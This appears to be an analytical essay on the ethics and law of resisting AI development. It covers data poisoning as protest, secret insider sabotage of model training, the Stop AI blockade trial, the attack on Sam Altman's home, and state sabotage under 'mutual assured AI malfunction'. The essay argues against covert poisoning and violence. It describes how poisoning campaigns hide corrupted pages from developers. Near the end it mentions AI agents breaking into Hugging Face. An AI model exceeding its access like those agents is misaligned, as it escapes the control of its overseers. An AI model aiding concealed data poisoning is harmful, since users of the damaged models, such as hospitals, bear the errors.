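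1. AI companies take people's work without permission or payment, and often ignore requests to stay out.
2. Governments allow this, though it may violate people's rights to privacy, copyright, safe work and a good education.
3. The law has been slow to offer a remedy.
4. In the past, people in a similar position disrupted the businesses responsible, and most of us now admire at least some of them.
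5. Data poisoning disrupts AI companies in the same way.
6. Data poisoning can therefore be an ethical form of civil disobedience.

The first four steps are plausible. The fifth is also plausible for the artist, but it fails for a campaign like Poison Fountain, which is meant to spread faulty material through the data that many developers share.

Parks broke the rule in front of a bus full of people, under her own name, and the police arrested her. Poison Fountain's organisers have published their aims but not their names, and site owners who join in can hide the links from readers, according to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. If they published a list of the corrupted pages, developers would delete them and the campaign would fail. A blockade still blocks the door when everyone knows who is sitting there, but this kind of poison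 works only while developers can't identify it. That is the main reason it fits civil disobedience so badly. (The artist doesn't have this problem, since she is happy for companies to find her pictures and throw them out.)

A defender of poisoning AI models could stop calling it "civil" and appeal to Delmas, who accepts that some resistance has to be secret. This is a better argument, but poisoners hide the danger from the users of the damaged models as well as from the companies. By contrast, people who sheltered escaped slaves kept the secret from slave-catchers, while the people they were helping knew about it.

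The users of poisoned models may have nothing to do with the race to superintelligence, and they include the hospitals and banks that TechRadar raised concerns about. Suppose 100 developers train on the same archive. Five of them make frontier models and filter out 99% of the poison, while the other 95 filter out half. Even if each frontier model has 100 times as many users as each of the others, about 90% of users' exposure to the poison will come from the smaller developers' models. These numbers are invented, but most of the exposure probably would come from smaller developers, because the campaign's main targets can best afford to protect themselves.

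People who poison data are still responsible for the harm it causes, even if they can argue that companies are to blame for using unchecked data, especially in medicine. A hospital's supplier certainly should check its data, but if someone loosens the bolts on a bridge and an inspector misses it, both are to blame.

Wilkowski doubts that poisoning counts as resistance to the exploitation of artists. In his example, Google's AI Overviews said in February that Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath was a cat who wears a top hat, speaks Cantonese and likes sweets. The episode is good evidence that such systems are easily made to repeat falsehoods, but it didn't get any artist paid. As protest, an absurd story like this has advantages over corrupted code, because it hurts nobody and people can understand the point as soon as they see the answer.

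### The employee who damages a model in secret

Staff at AI companies could do far more damage than outsiders. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of a model, and later sued him for about $1.1 million. The company denied rumours of much larger losses and said that its commercial products were unaffected. News reports attributed his actions to a quarrel over computing resources, so this was not sabotage on moral grounds, but the case suggests that sabotage by insiders may have only a limited effect.

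A conscientious saboteur has to choose between damage that colleagues will notice and damage that they won't. The company can undo damage it notices by going back to a saved copy of the model, which loses it perhaps a few weeks. If nobody notices, the company will release the damaged model on schedule and its users will suffer. Suppose the damage causes one extra wrong answer in every thousand medical questions, and people ask ten million such questions a week. The saboteur would be responsible for 10,000 extra wrong answers a week.

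She would also have passed over lawful options, such as refusing the work, resigning, signing an open letter or, at some companies, talking to outside evaluators. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

If an employee knew that her company would switch on a lethal superintelligence tomorrow and that no one would listen to her, secret sabotage would be as justifiable as secretly disabling a bomb, and it would be absurd to insist that she announce it first. The difficulty is that she could be mistaken. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. If 500 employees could each sabotage a model, and each had a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that it was necessary, the chance that at least one of them would do it is over 99%. So if an employee is the only one who thinks sabotage is justified, among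 hundreds of colleagues with the same information, she has reason to suspect that she is wrong.

### What the law forbids

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly send information or code to a computer and thereby intentionally damage it without authorisation. Damage includes harm to the integrity of data or a program. An employee who corrupts a model would very likely be guilty. The law is less clear for a site owner who serves poisoned data to AI crawlers, because he sends nothing until a crawler requests it, and no well-known case has settled the question. A prosecutor would have to prove intent, and a public promise to damage AI would make that easier, even though philosophers look more favourably on sabotage done openly.

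Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a program or the reliability of data. It also covers recklessness, so someone who poisons data without meaning to harm a hospital could still be guilty of an offence. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who intentionally and without right damage data or seriously hinder a computer system, though states may ignore minor cases. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to guard against data poisoning.

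Altering one's own pictures is generally lawful in all three places. EU copyright law lets owners use a machine-readable notice to forbid commercial data mining of their work. A company that ignores the notice may be breaking the law, but that doesn't automatically give the owner a right to damage the company's model.

### Stop AI and the plea of necessity

Stop AI, a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area, comes much closer to Rawls's definition. Its members want a permanent worldwide ban on developing AI that could surpass people, because they think such AI will probably cause human extinction. They began blocking OpenAI's entrances in October 2024. On 22 February 2025, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*, members chained and padlocked the company's front door and sat down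 in front of it. The police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain.

One of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, stood trial in 2026. Before the hearing she said she was willing to accept the consequences and cared mainly about getting the message out, as Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports. She pleaded not guilty on grounds of necessity, a defense that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Her plea is compatible with Rawls's condition, because she argued it in open court and served the sentence when she lost.

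In California, a defendant who pleads necessity must show, among other things, that she acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, didn't create a greater danger than she prevented, and reasonably believed that her act was necessary. Kaufmyn's lawyer tried to make Sam Altman testify, but the court quashed the subpoena. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley researcher who had signed the 2023 pause letter, testified for the defence.

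IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* reports that the jury rejected the argument and convicted her in June. Juries don't give reasons, but two of the requirements look especially hard to meet. The police had offered her a legal alternative a few feet away. And even someone certain that OpenAI was about to destroy the world would struggle to explain how chaining one door would prevent it. The blockade took place on a Saturday, when it can't have kept many people from working, let alone interrupted a training run in a distant data centre.

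American courts are generally unsympathetic to the necessity defence when protesters break a law they don't object to. Suber (1999) notes in *Civil Disobedience* that protesters classically break the very law they oppose, and only sometimes one they find unobjectionable, such as a trespass law. In 1991 a federal appeals court heard the case of people who had disrupted a tax office over American policy in El Salvador, and ruled that protesters who break an unrelated law can never plead necessity. It reasoned that they always have a legal alternative, because Congress can change its mind. The ruling doesn't bind California's own courts, and it concerned government policy rather than a company like OpenAI, but its reasoning would apply to anyone who wants a law against superintelligence.

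David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports direct action, said shortly before Kaufmyn was due in court that the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". If that were literally true, nobody would expect people to try political remedies before defending themselves. The philosopher Jason Brennan has argued that people may defend themselves against officials on the same terms as against anyone else, and the same idea could apply to companies. But *The Ethics of (Un)Civil Resistance* (2019), a review of his book and Delmas's, criticizes Brennan for not saying what kinds of unjust threat would trigger this right. AI's danger is also less certain than that of a visible gun, and closing OpenAI would leave other companies in place, whereas taking a gun away would end the threat.

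In *Expert Report for R. v. Breen*, Brownlee (2023) proposes a defence for nonviolent climate activists that would suit Kaufmyn better than necessity, which amounts to a claim that the act was right. Brownlee would let a defendant plead that she acted from deep conviction, which would excuse her even if she was wrong. The evidence of the activists' conviction is their willingness to be seen and to take risks, so this excuse would not help an anonymous poisoner or a secretive employee.

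The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve, starting on 14 August, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could pay off her fines with 128 hours of community service, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Her lawyer said that free-speech concerns had led the judge to dismiss the charge of interfering with a business, but later reports still list it.

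The blockades meet most of the conditions but fail on the chance of success and perhaps on the exhaustion of lawful means. They did little harm, though chaining a door could have been dangerous in a fire. In early 2025, the activists could say that years of letters and warnings had achieved nothing. That has been harder to argue since September 2026, when members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence and the head of Anthropic asked for a slowdown.

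Civil disobedience can also succeed by changing minds. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* quotes the activists as saying that their blockades had drawn attention around the world. Yet Gazetteer SF was the only outlet to respond to the press release for their news conference on the first day of the trial. Punishment seems to have brought Kaufmyn more attention than the blockade did. By November, Democracy Now! was introducing her to a national audience as probably the first person to go to jail for protesting against the development of AI. That attention doesn't show that she changed anyone's mind. Her own group has begun to demonstrate outside City Hall instead, because it thinks it is legislators who need to stop the companies.

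Guido Reichstadter, another of the Stop AI defendants, had also tried a form of protest that harms only the protester. In 2025 he went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, demanding that Amodei meet him, acknowledge the risk of extinction and call for an end to AI development. He gave up after 30 days without a reply because, he said, his body was beginning to shut down. Hunger strikes have worked best in prisons, where the authorities are responsible for keeping the striker alive, as British ministers were when suffragettes refused food. Amodei had no such responsibility for Reichstadter. Amodei called for a slowdown a year later, though nothing in his stated reasons suggests that the hunger strike influenced him.

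## Violence by individuals and force by states

In April 2026, about six months after Guido Reichstadter ended his hunger strike, someone threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. People soon argued about whether anyone who believes AI may kill everyone is bound to favour violence.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of travelling to San Francisco to kill Altman. They say he threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house at about 4 a.m. on 10 April, setting fire to an outside gate. Within an hour, they say, he was hitting the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and telling security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Neither incident injured anyone. According to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), police found a document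 on him that discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction".

California has charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard, among other crimes. The state charges carry from 19 years to life in prison. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, according to a statement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). (Federal law counts a firebomb as a firearm.)

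Diamond Ward, the lawyer for the man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home, called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). She told reporters that he had publicly argued for peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, and blamed his actions on a mental health crisis (Newsday, 2026). He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson in May (Rodriguez, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026).

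In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they thought he might have had help (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). In July, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution. Ward said the man had been suffering from acute psychosis, but that the defence wasn't asking for treatment instead of prosecution at the time. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

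Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reported that federal authorities were labelling the attack domestic terrorism. US attorney Craig Missakian was more careful. In his full sentence, quoted in California Insider's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder for Molotov Attack*, he promised to treat it as terrorism "if the evidence shows" that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

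SFist's *Two Arrested in Shooting Near Sam Altman's Home Following Separate Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that two days after the firebomb, police arrested a man and a woman on suspicion of firing a single shot from a car near Altman's home. OpenAI told Fox News that the shot had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated his home was the target. Around the same time, someone fired into the house of a local councillor who supported a data centre. It was unclear whether that shooting was related to AI.

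### How the protest groups responded

PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack. PauseAI rejects all illegal protest. Stop AI's members are willing to face arrest for blocking doors, but the group has had a policy of nonviolence since it began and counts property damage as violence.

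Stop AI had already applied that policy to one of its founders, Sam Kirchner. In November 2025 the group said that he had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. His statements made the other member afraid that he might get a weapon and use it against people who work at AI companies. Stop AI expelled him and told the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Kirchner disappeared. The accusations come from Stop AI itself, and the attack its members feared didn't take place.

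Reporting a founder to the police is embarrassing for a small group that depends on its reputation, so it is fairly good evidence that Stop AI is sincerely committed to nonviolence. But a group can expel only its own members, and it has no control over outsiders who read its arguments and draw their own conclusions.

### The charge of inconsistency

For several years some accelerationists have told people who fear extinction that if they really believed it, they would be bombing AI companies. Spelled out, the argument is:

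1. Some people believe that AI will probably kill everyone unless somebody stops it.
2. Compared with the death of everyone, killing a few people or burning down a building is a small evil.
3. People should choose the smaller evil.
4. Anyone who holds the belief in step 1 should therefore favour violence.

Some critics conclude that people who reject violence can't really believe AI is so dangerous. Others conclude that the belief itself is dangerous and that people should stop spreading it. Neither conclusion shows that the belief is false. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), published after the attack, mocks the idea that a claim can't be true if it could be used to argue for violence.

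The argument also fails when applied to other beliefs. Many people who think abortion is murder are horrified when someone attacks a clinic, and we don't usually accuse them of pretending. Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down is a form of murder, but people don't infer that he ought to favour attacks on regulators.

The argument includes no reason to think that violence would prevent the extinction. Step 2 compares the deaths of a few people with the deaths of everyone, as though killing the few would save the rest. If an attack wouldn't stop AI, it would kill people without preventing the extinction.

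According to the federal complaint, police found a document on Moreno-Gama which said that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example to show he was sincere. If that is what he wrote, he had accepted the accelerationists' premise that violence is how a person proves he believes something. People who feared nuclear war in 1945 worked on treaties. As Yudkowsky points out, they didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove how worried they were, because that would have done nothing about the arms race.

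### Whether an attack could slow AI down

Yudkowsky argues that no individual or company matters enough for an attack to help. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close it down, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research altogether, its researchers would go to other companies. If a government ruined one company, the others would buy its share of Nvidia's chips. If a researcher had a secret, others would find it a few months later.

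He compares violence against AI companies to a parent killing puppies to cure a child's cancer. However sure the parent is of the diagnosis, killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. One commenter objected that this comparison is too easy, since puppies have nothing to do with cancer but Altman does have some influence on AI. The commenter suggested comparing the attacker to someone who bombs nuclear power stations to end cancer. This comparison is better because it gives the attacker a reason that is bad but not absurd.

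The one rough test of how much depends on Altman came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed him. Within days Microsoft had offered him a job, and nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him there. The board took him back less than a week after the dismissal. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that researchers would carry on somewhere else. It also suggests that the staff didn't see their leader as interchangeable, so losing him might have slowed OpenAI, though its rivals would have kept working.

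Yudkowsky goes further and says the extra time wouldn't matter. If someone shut down 5% of AI research today, he writes, "We end up 100% dead after slightly more time." This position is odd for a supporter of slowing AI, because many of his allies are campaigning for a short delay.

If superintelligence is five years away and progress is proportional to the number of researchers, permanently losing 5% of them would delay it by about three months (5 / 0.95 ≈ 5.26 years). Yudkowsky expects a shorter delay, because research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of people doing it. Three months is also the longest waiting period that Dario Amodei has proposed for a powerful new model, so if a delay of that length is worthless, his proposal is too.

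Yudkowsky could accept that. He wants a worldwide ban with no end date, and thinks that everyone would still die after a short delay without one. But even on his view, a short delay has some value. If all 8.2 billion people lived three months longer, they would live about two billion more years in total, and diplomats would have three more months to negotiate the ban. For people who think alignment research is making progress, a delay of a few months can be very valuable, as the break-even calculations for delay show.

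So anyone who campaigns for pacing needs a different reason to think an attack wouldn't help. A good reason is that an attack on one company gives its rivals a lead and doesn't make anyone test more carefully, whereas Amodei's waiting period would apply to every company, and the companies would use it to test a model before relying on it. An attack also gives frightened companies a reason to become more secretive, and it could lead governments to treat AI as a matter of national security, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder. A three-month delay caused by an attack might therefore leave people less safe.

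Yudkowsky also notes that some accelerationists goad their opponents to be violent, and argues that they wouldn't if they expected violence to slow AI down. These taunts are weak evidence, because a person who posts "why aren't you bombing them?" is often just trying to win an argument, and even someone who sincerely hopes for an attack could be wrong about whom it would help.

### Whether it would be wrong even if it worked

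Saying only that violence wouldn't work seems to allow murder in cases where it would. Several of Yudkowsky's readers noticed this, and some asked him whether terrorism would be justified if it could stop AI. He denied having said that it would be and referred them to his 2008 essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)".

That essay argues that people are bad at deciding when to break moral rules because they evolved to seek power while sincerely believing they were seeking it for everyone's good. They therefore conclude that killing somebody would make the world better far more often than it actually would. On this view, someone who reaches that conclusion should trust the rule against murder more than their own reasoning, even when the reasoning looks sound to them. The essay leaves open whether a perfect reasoner could ever justify such a killing, but a person who attacks someone's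 home with a firebomb is unlikely to be one.

Others would say that the calculation was a mistake from the start. Altman has a husband and a young child, and a guard was on duty at his home. They have a right not to be killed, and that right doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the risk from AI.

A defender of violence might call an attack on an AI executive self-defence. But that plea is no stronger here than it was for the blockade of OpenAI, since the threat isn't immediate and other people would continue Altman's work. The guard and the child threaten nobody. (The conditions for justified resistance, which secret sabotage already struggles to meet, rule out an attack like this one very clearly.)

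It makes sense for campaigners to argue both that violence is wrong and that it won't work. The moral argument is more important, and it would still hold if the facts about the AI industry changed. But someone who has already convinced himself that murder is justified thinks he has answered the moral argument, and he might still listen if told that his plan won't work.

### Property and Andreas Malm

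Ward's phrase "a property crime" assumes that damaging things is much less serious than hurting people. The Swedish writer Andreas Malm built a case for sabotage on that difference in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), which is about climate change and, despite its title, contains an argument and no instructions. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Every new coal mine or pipeline commits the world to decades of further emissions.
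2. Governments keep approving them, after decades of peaceful protest.
3. Movements that people now remember as peaceful had a militant wing that helped them win, such as the suffragettes who burned empty buildings.
4. Destroying a machine is a kind of violence, but a far less serious kind than violence against a person, because a machine can't suffer.
5. Activists should therefore damage the equipment that causes emissions, without hurting anyone, until investors find it too risky and states are forced to ban it.

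Malm is right about the fourth step. Breaking a window and breaking an arm are different wrongs and need different words. Stop AI nevertheless counts both as violence, and it has practical reasons to do so. Much of the public does the same, so a group that burns an empty warehouse will look violent whatever definition it uses. Attacks on property can also escalate if a guard tries to stop them, and attackers can't always be sure that a building is empty. Suffragettes who attacked letter boxes burned several postal workers, although they had meant to destroy only the post.

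The third step is more doubtful. The suffragettes suspended their campaign when war broke out in August 1914, and Parliament gave some women the vote in 1918. Historians still disagree about whether the arson hastened or delayed this. James Wilt, reviewing Malm's book in the magazine *Canadian Dimension*, complained that it ignores what the state does to saboteurs and to the movements around them. For example, Jessica Reznicek, whom Malm admires, damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline, which was carrying oil by the time she was sentenced in 2021. An American judge applied a sentencing rule meant for terrorism and gave her eight years in prison.

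Even people who find Malm convincing on climate change should hesitate to apply his argument to AI. If activists prevent a coal plant from opening and nobody builds a replacement, the atmosphere contains a little less carbon dioxide and the world is a little cooler. Yudkowsky makes this comparison. The benefit is roughly proportional to the effort. Closing a data centre in Ohio doesn't make superintelligence slightly less lethal, and its computers may also have held a hospital's records.

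Malm's strategy of frightening investors faces a similar difficulty. A power company that expects a modest return may give up if sabotage adds 10% to its costs, but AI companies hope to earn so much that they would probably hire more guards and carry on.

### The evidence on violent and nonviolent protest

Campaigners who reject violence often say it would discredit them, and *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* appeals to statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often. The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns, from 1900 to 2006, that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupying army or win independence for a territory. They found that 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They think the main reason is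 that far more people are willing to join a peaceful campaign, including people whom soldiers and officials would hesitate to hurt.

The gap is large, but nonviolence may not explain all of it. People may take up arms mostly where peaceful protest has no hope, so the violent campaigns may have faced harder opponents from the start. Chenoweth and Stephan controlled for how repressive and how powerful each government was, and nonviolent campaigns still did better. But Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley studied 103 nondemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots made political reform more likely. Many of those riots were part of movements that other researchers had counted as nonviolent.

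Success rates have also fallen. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, and only 8% of violent ones.

More importantly, people who want a law about AI aren't trying to overthrow a government, and a firebombing by one man isn't a campaign. Studies of public opinion are closer to their situation. Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined experiments in which people read about a real or invented protest and then said how much they supported its cause. Reading about a nonviolent protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Reading about a violent one changed support by −0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12. The experiments show fairly clearly that peaceful protest increases support for a cause, but they don't show that violent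 protest raises or lowers it.

Omar Wasow (2020) studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that the Democratic vote for president rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in counties near nonviolent protests. To estimate the effect of violent protests, he used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets but otherwise has little effect on how they vote. He concluded that violent protests probably moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters to the Republicans in 1968, which may have decided that year's election. But violence doesn't always produce a backlash. Ryan Enos and colleagues (2019) found that after the Los Angeles riot of 1992, local voters became more willing to pay for public schools.

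Malm hopes for a radical flank effect, in which a movement's extreme members change how much support its moderate members get. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate group that campaigned for animals or the climate, and some also read about a more radical group in the same movement. When the radical group used tactics such as destroying property, the moderate group seemed more reasonable by comparison and gained support. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar when they surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted a London motorway for a week. Those who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group.

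This is evidence against the claim that extremists always hurt their own side, but its relevance to the attack on Altman is limited. Just Stop Oil's campaign was disruptive but nonviolent. Readers in the experiments learned about the two groups together and could easily tell them apart, but most people have never heard of PauseAI and may group anyone who talks about extinction with whoever firebombed his house. The experiments also measured sympathy rather than changes in the law, and the researchers didn't ask participants about an attempt to kill someone.

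Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared 106 nonviolent campaigns, some with an armed group fighting alongside them and some without. The armed groups had no consistent direct effect on whether a campaign succeeded, but they tended to reduce the number of people who took part, and large numbers made these campaigns strong.

One of Yudkowsky's commenters, who had reviewed this literature, was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but gave only a 40% chance that violent ones backfire. These estimates seem about right for protests in general. Another commenter replied that researchers and journals may be reluctant to publish evidence that violence works. That is possible, although the riot studies were published. I would guess that an assassination attempt is more likely to backfire than a riot, but there is almost no direct evidence.

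### Lawful force and unlawful violence

Yudkowsky opposes attacks by individuals but thinks governments should be prepared to use force. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that these positions are consistent. The state will eventually send armed officers after someone who refuses to pay taxes, but everyone knows the rule in advance and can stay safe by paying. Unlike a firebombing at night, this kind of force is predictable and avoidable, and it comes from a short list of known sources. The state's rules may be unjust, but people can still plan their lives around them.

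Eliezer Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to gather the specialised chips that train and run large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, he wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Critics turned this into a call for bombing data centres, and he has complained ever since that they invented the quotation. The complaint is fair, because he was describing how states might enforce a ban, not inviting anyone to attack a building. But his critics had good reason to be alarmed, because the same article said that governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

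His own example is North Korea stealing chips and building a secret data centre. He thinks the United States and China should then warn it to shut the site down, and destroy the site with conventional weapons if it refuses. He doubts that North Korea would answer with nuclear weapons, since that would end badly for its leaders. He wants governments to state the threat plainly in advance, because wars often start when one country misjudges what another will do.

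But a treaty doesn't bind a country that hasn't signed it, and the United Nations Charter generally forbids attacking another country except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Such a strike could be predictable and avoidable but still illegal. Yudkowsky's distinction works best for governments that follow their own rules. One commenter argued that states can also be capricious, and gave the example of Charles I, whom the English Parliament fought because he was breaking the law.

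Clear threats can also fail. Britain publicly promised to defend Poland in 1939, but Hitler's foreign minister persuaded him that the British were bluffing. A country that believes a threat may hide its project instead of abandoning it. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq put more money and people into a secret weapons programme. Supervising the chips would therefore do more to enforce a ban than the threat of missiles, which would matter only if supervision failed.

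### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Yudkowsky's plan needs a treaty between rivals. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described how rivals might restrain one another without one. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that discouraged nuclear war. Their reasoning is roughly this:

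1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could dominate every other state.
2. A state that lost control of one could destroy every other state.
3. Either result threatens its rivals' survival, so they have a strong reason to stop the project first.
4. They can do so, because AI projects are easy to sabotage, by covert interference, by cyberattacks or in the last resort by missiles.
5. A state that expects this has little reason to make a bid for superintelligence.

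Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the position of the great powers. Their proposal is to make it more stable.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. A country with missile submarines can wait to see whether an enemy attacks because it can still retaliate, but a country that waits to see whether its rival completes a superintelligence may have no chance to respond. MAIM therefore requires governments to act early, on evidence that may be poor.

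Critics doubt that states could detect a rival's bid for AI dominance in time. Progress might come from a better algorithm, which satellite images wouldn't show, or from training spread over many sites. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied that deterrence doesn't need perfect information. They argued that spies, hackers and talkative employees can reveal a lot about a project involving thousands of people, and that a government will be deterred if it fears its rivals will find out.

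How likely sabotage must be to deter a state from racing to develop AI depends on the stakes. Suppose the state would gain ten units by winning and lose one unit, the value of its ruined project, if rivals sabotaged it. Racing then looks worthwhile unless the chance that rivals stop it is above 91%. If the state would lose ten units instead, the threshold falls to 50%. Wrecking a data centre may therefore be too small a penalty to deter a government that expects winning to bring it world dominance, though a government that also fears losing control of its AI would need less deterring.

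False alarms are a more serious problem. Suppose there are twenty large training runs in a year, one of which is a real bid for superintelligence. If intelligence agencies correctly identify a bid 90% of the time and wrongly suspect 10% of ordinary runs, they will raise an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. About two-thirds of the sabotage would then hit ordinary projects.

A government whose data centre was blown up might retaliate, and the exchange could grow into a war. To reduce this risk, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states agree in advance on which actions would provoke which responses, start with the mildest responses, and build large data centres far from cities. These measures would help, but mild sabotage is usually secret, and a state that mistakes it for an ordinary fault won't be deterred by it.

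The closest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel. It destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. No war followed, which supports the claim that states can use limited sabotage without losing control of events. But Iran replaced the machines and went on to enrich more uranium than before. The sabotage delayed the programme somewhat, and diplomats still had to negotiate limits on it in 2015.

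AI agents that act without orders make it harder to know whom to blame. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had instead broken into a Chinese laboratory and damaged a training run, China's government could easily have mistaken it for American sabotage and responded in kind. The channel for reporting AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up could prevent such a mistake, if each government believed the other's reports.
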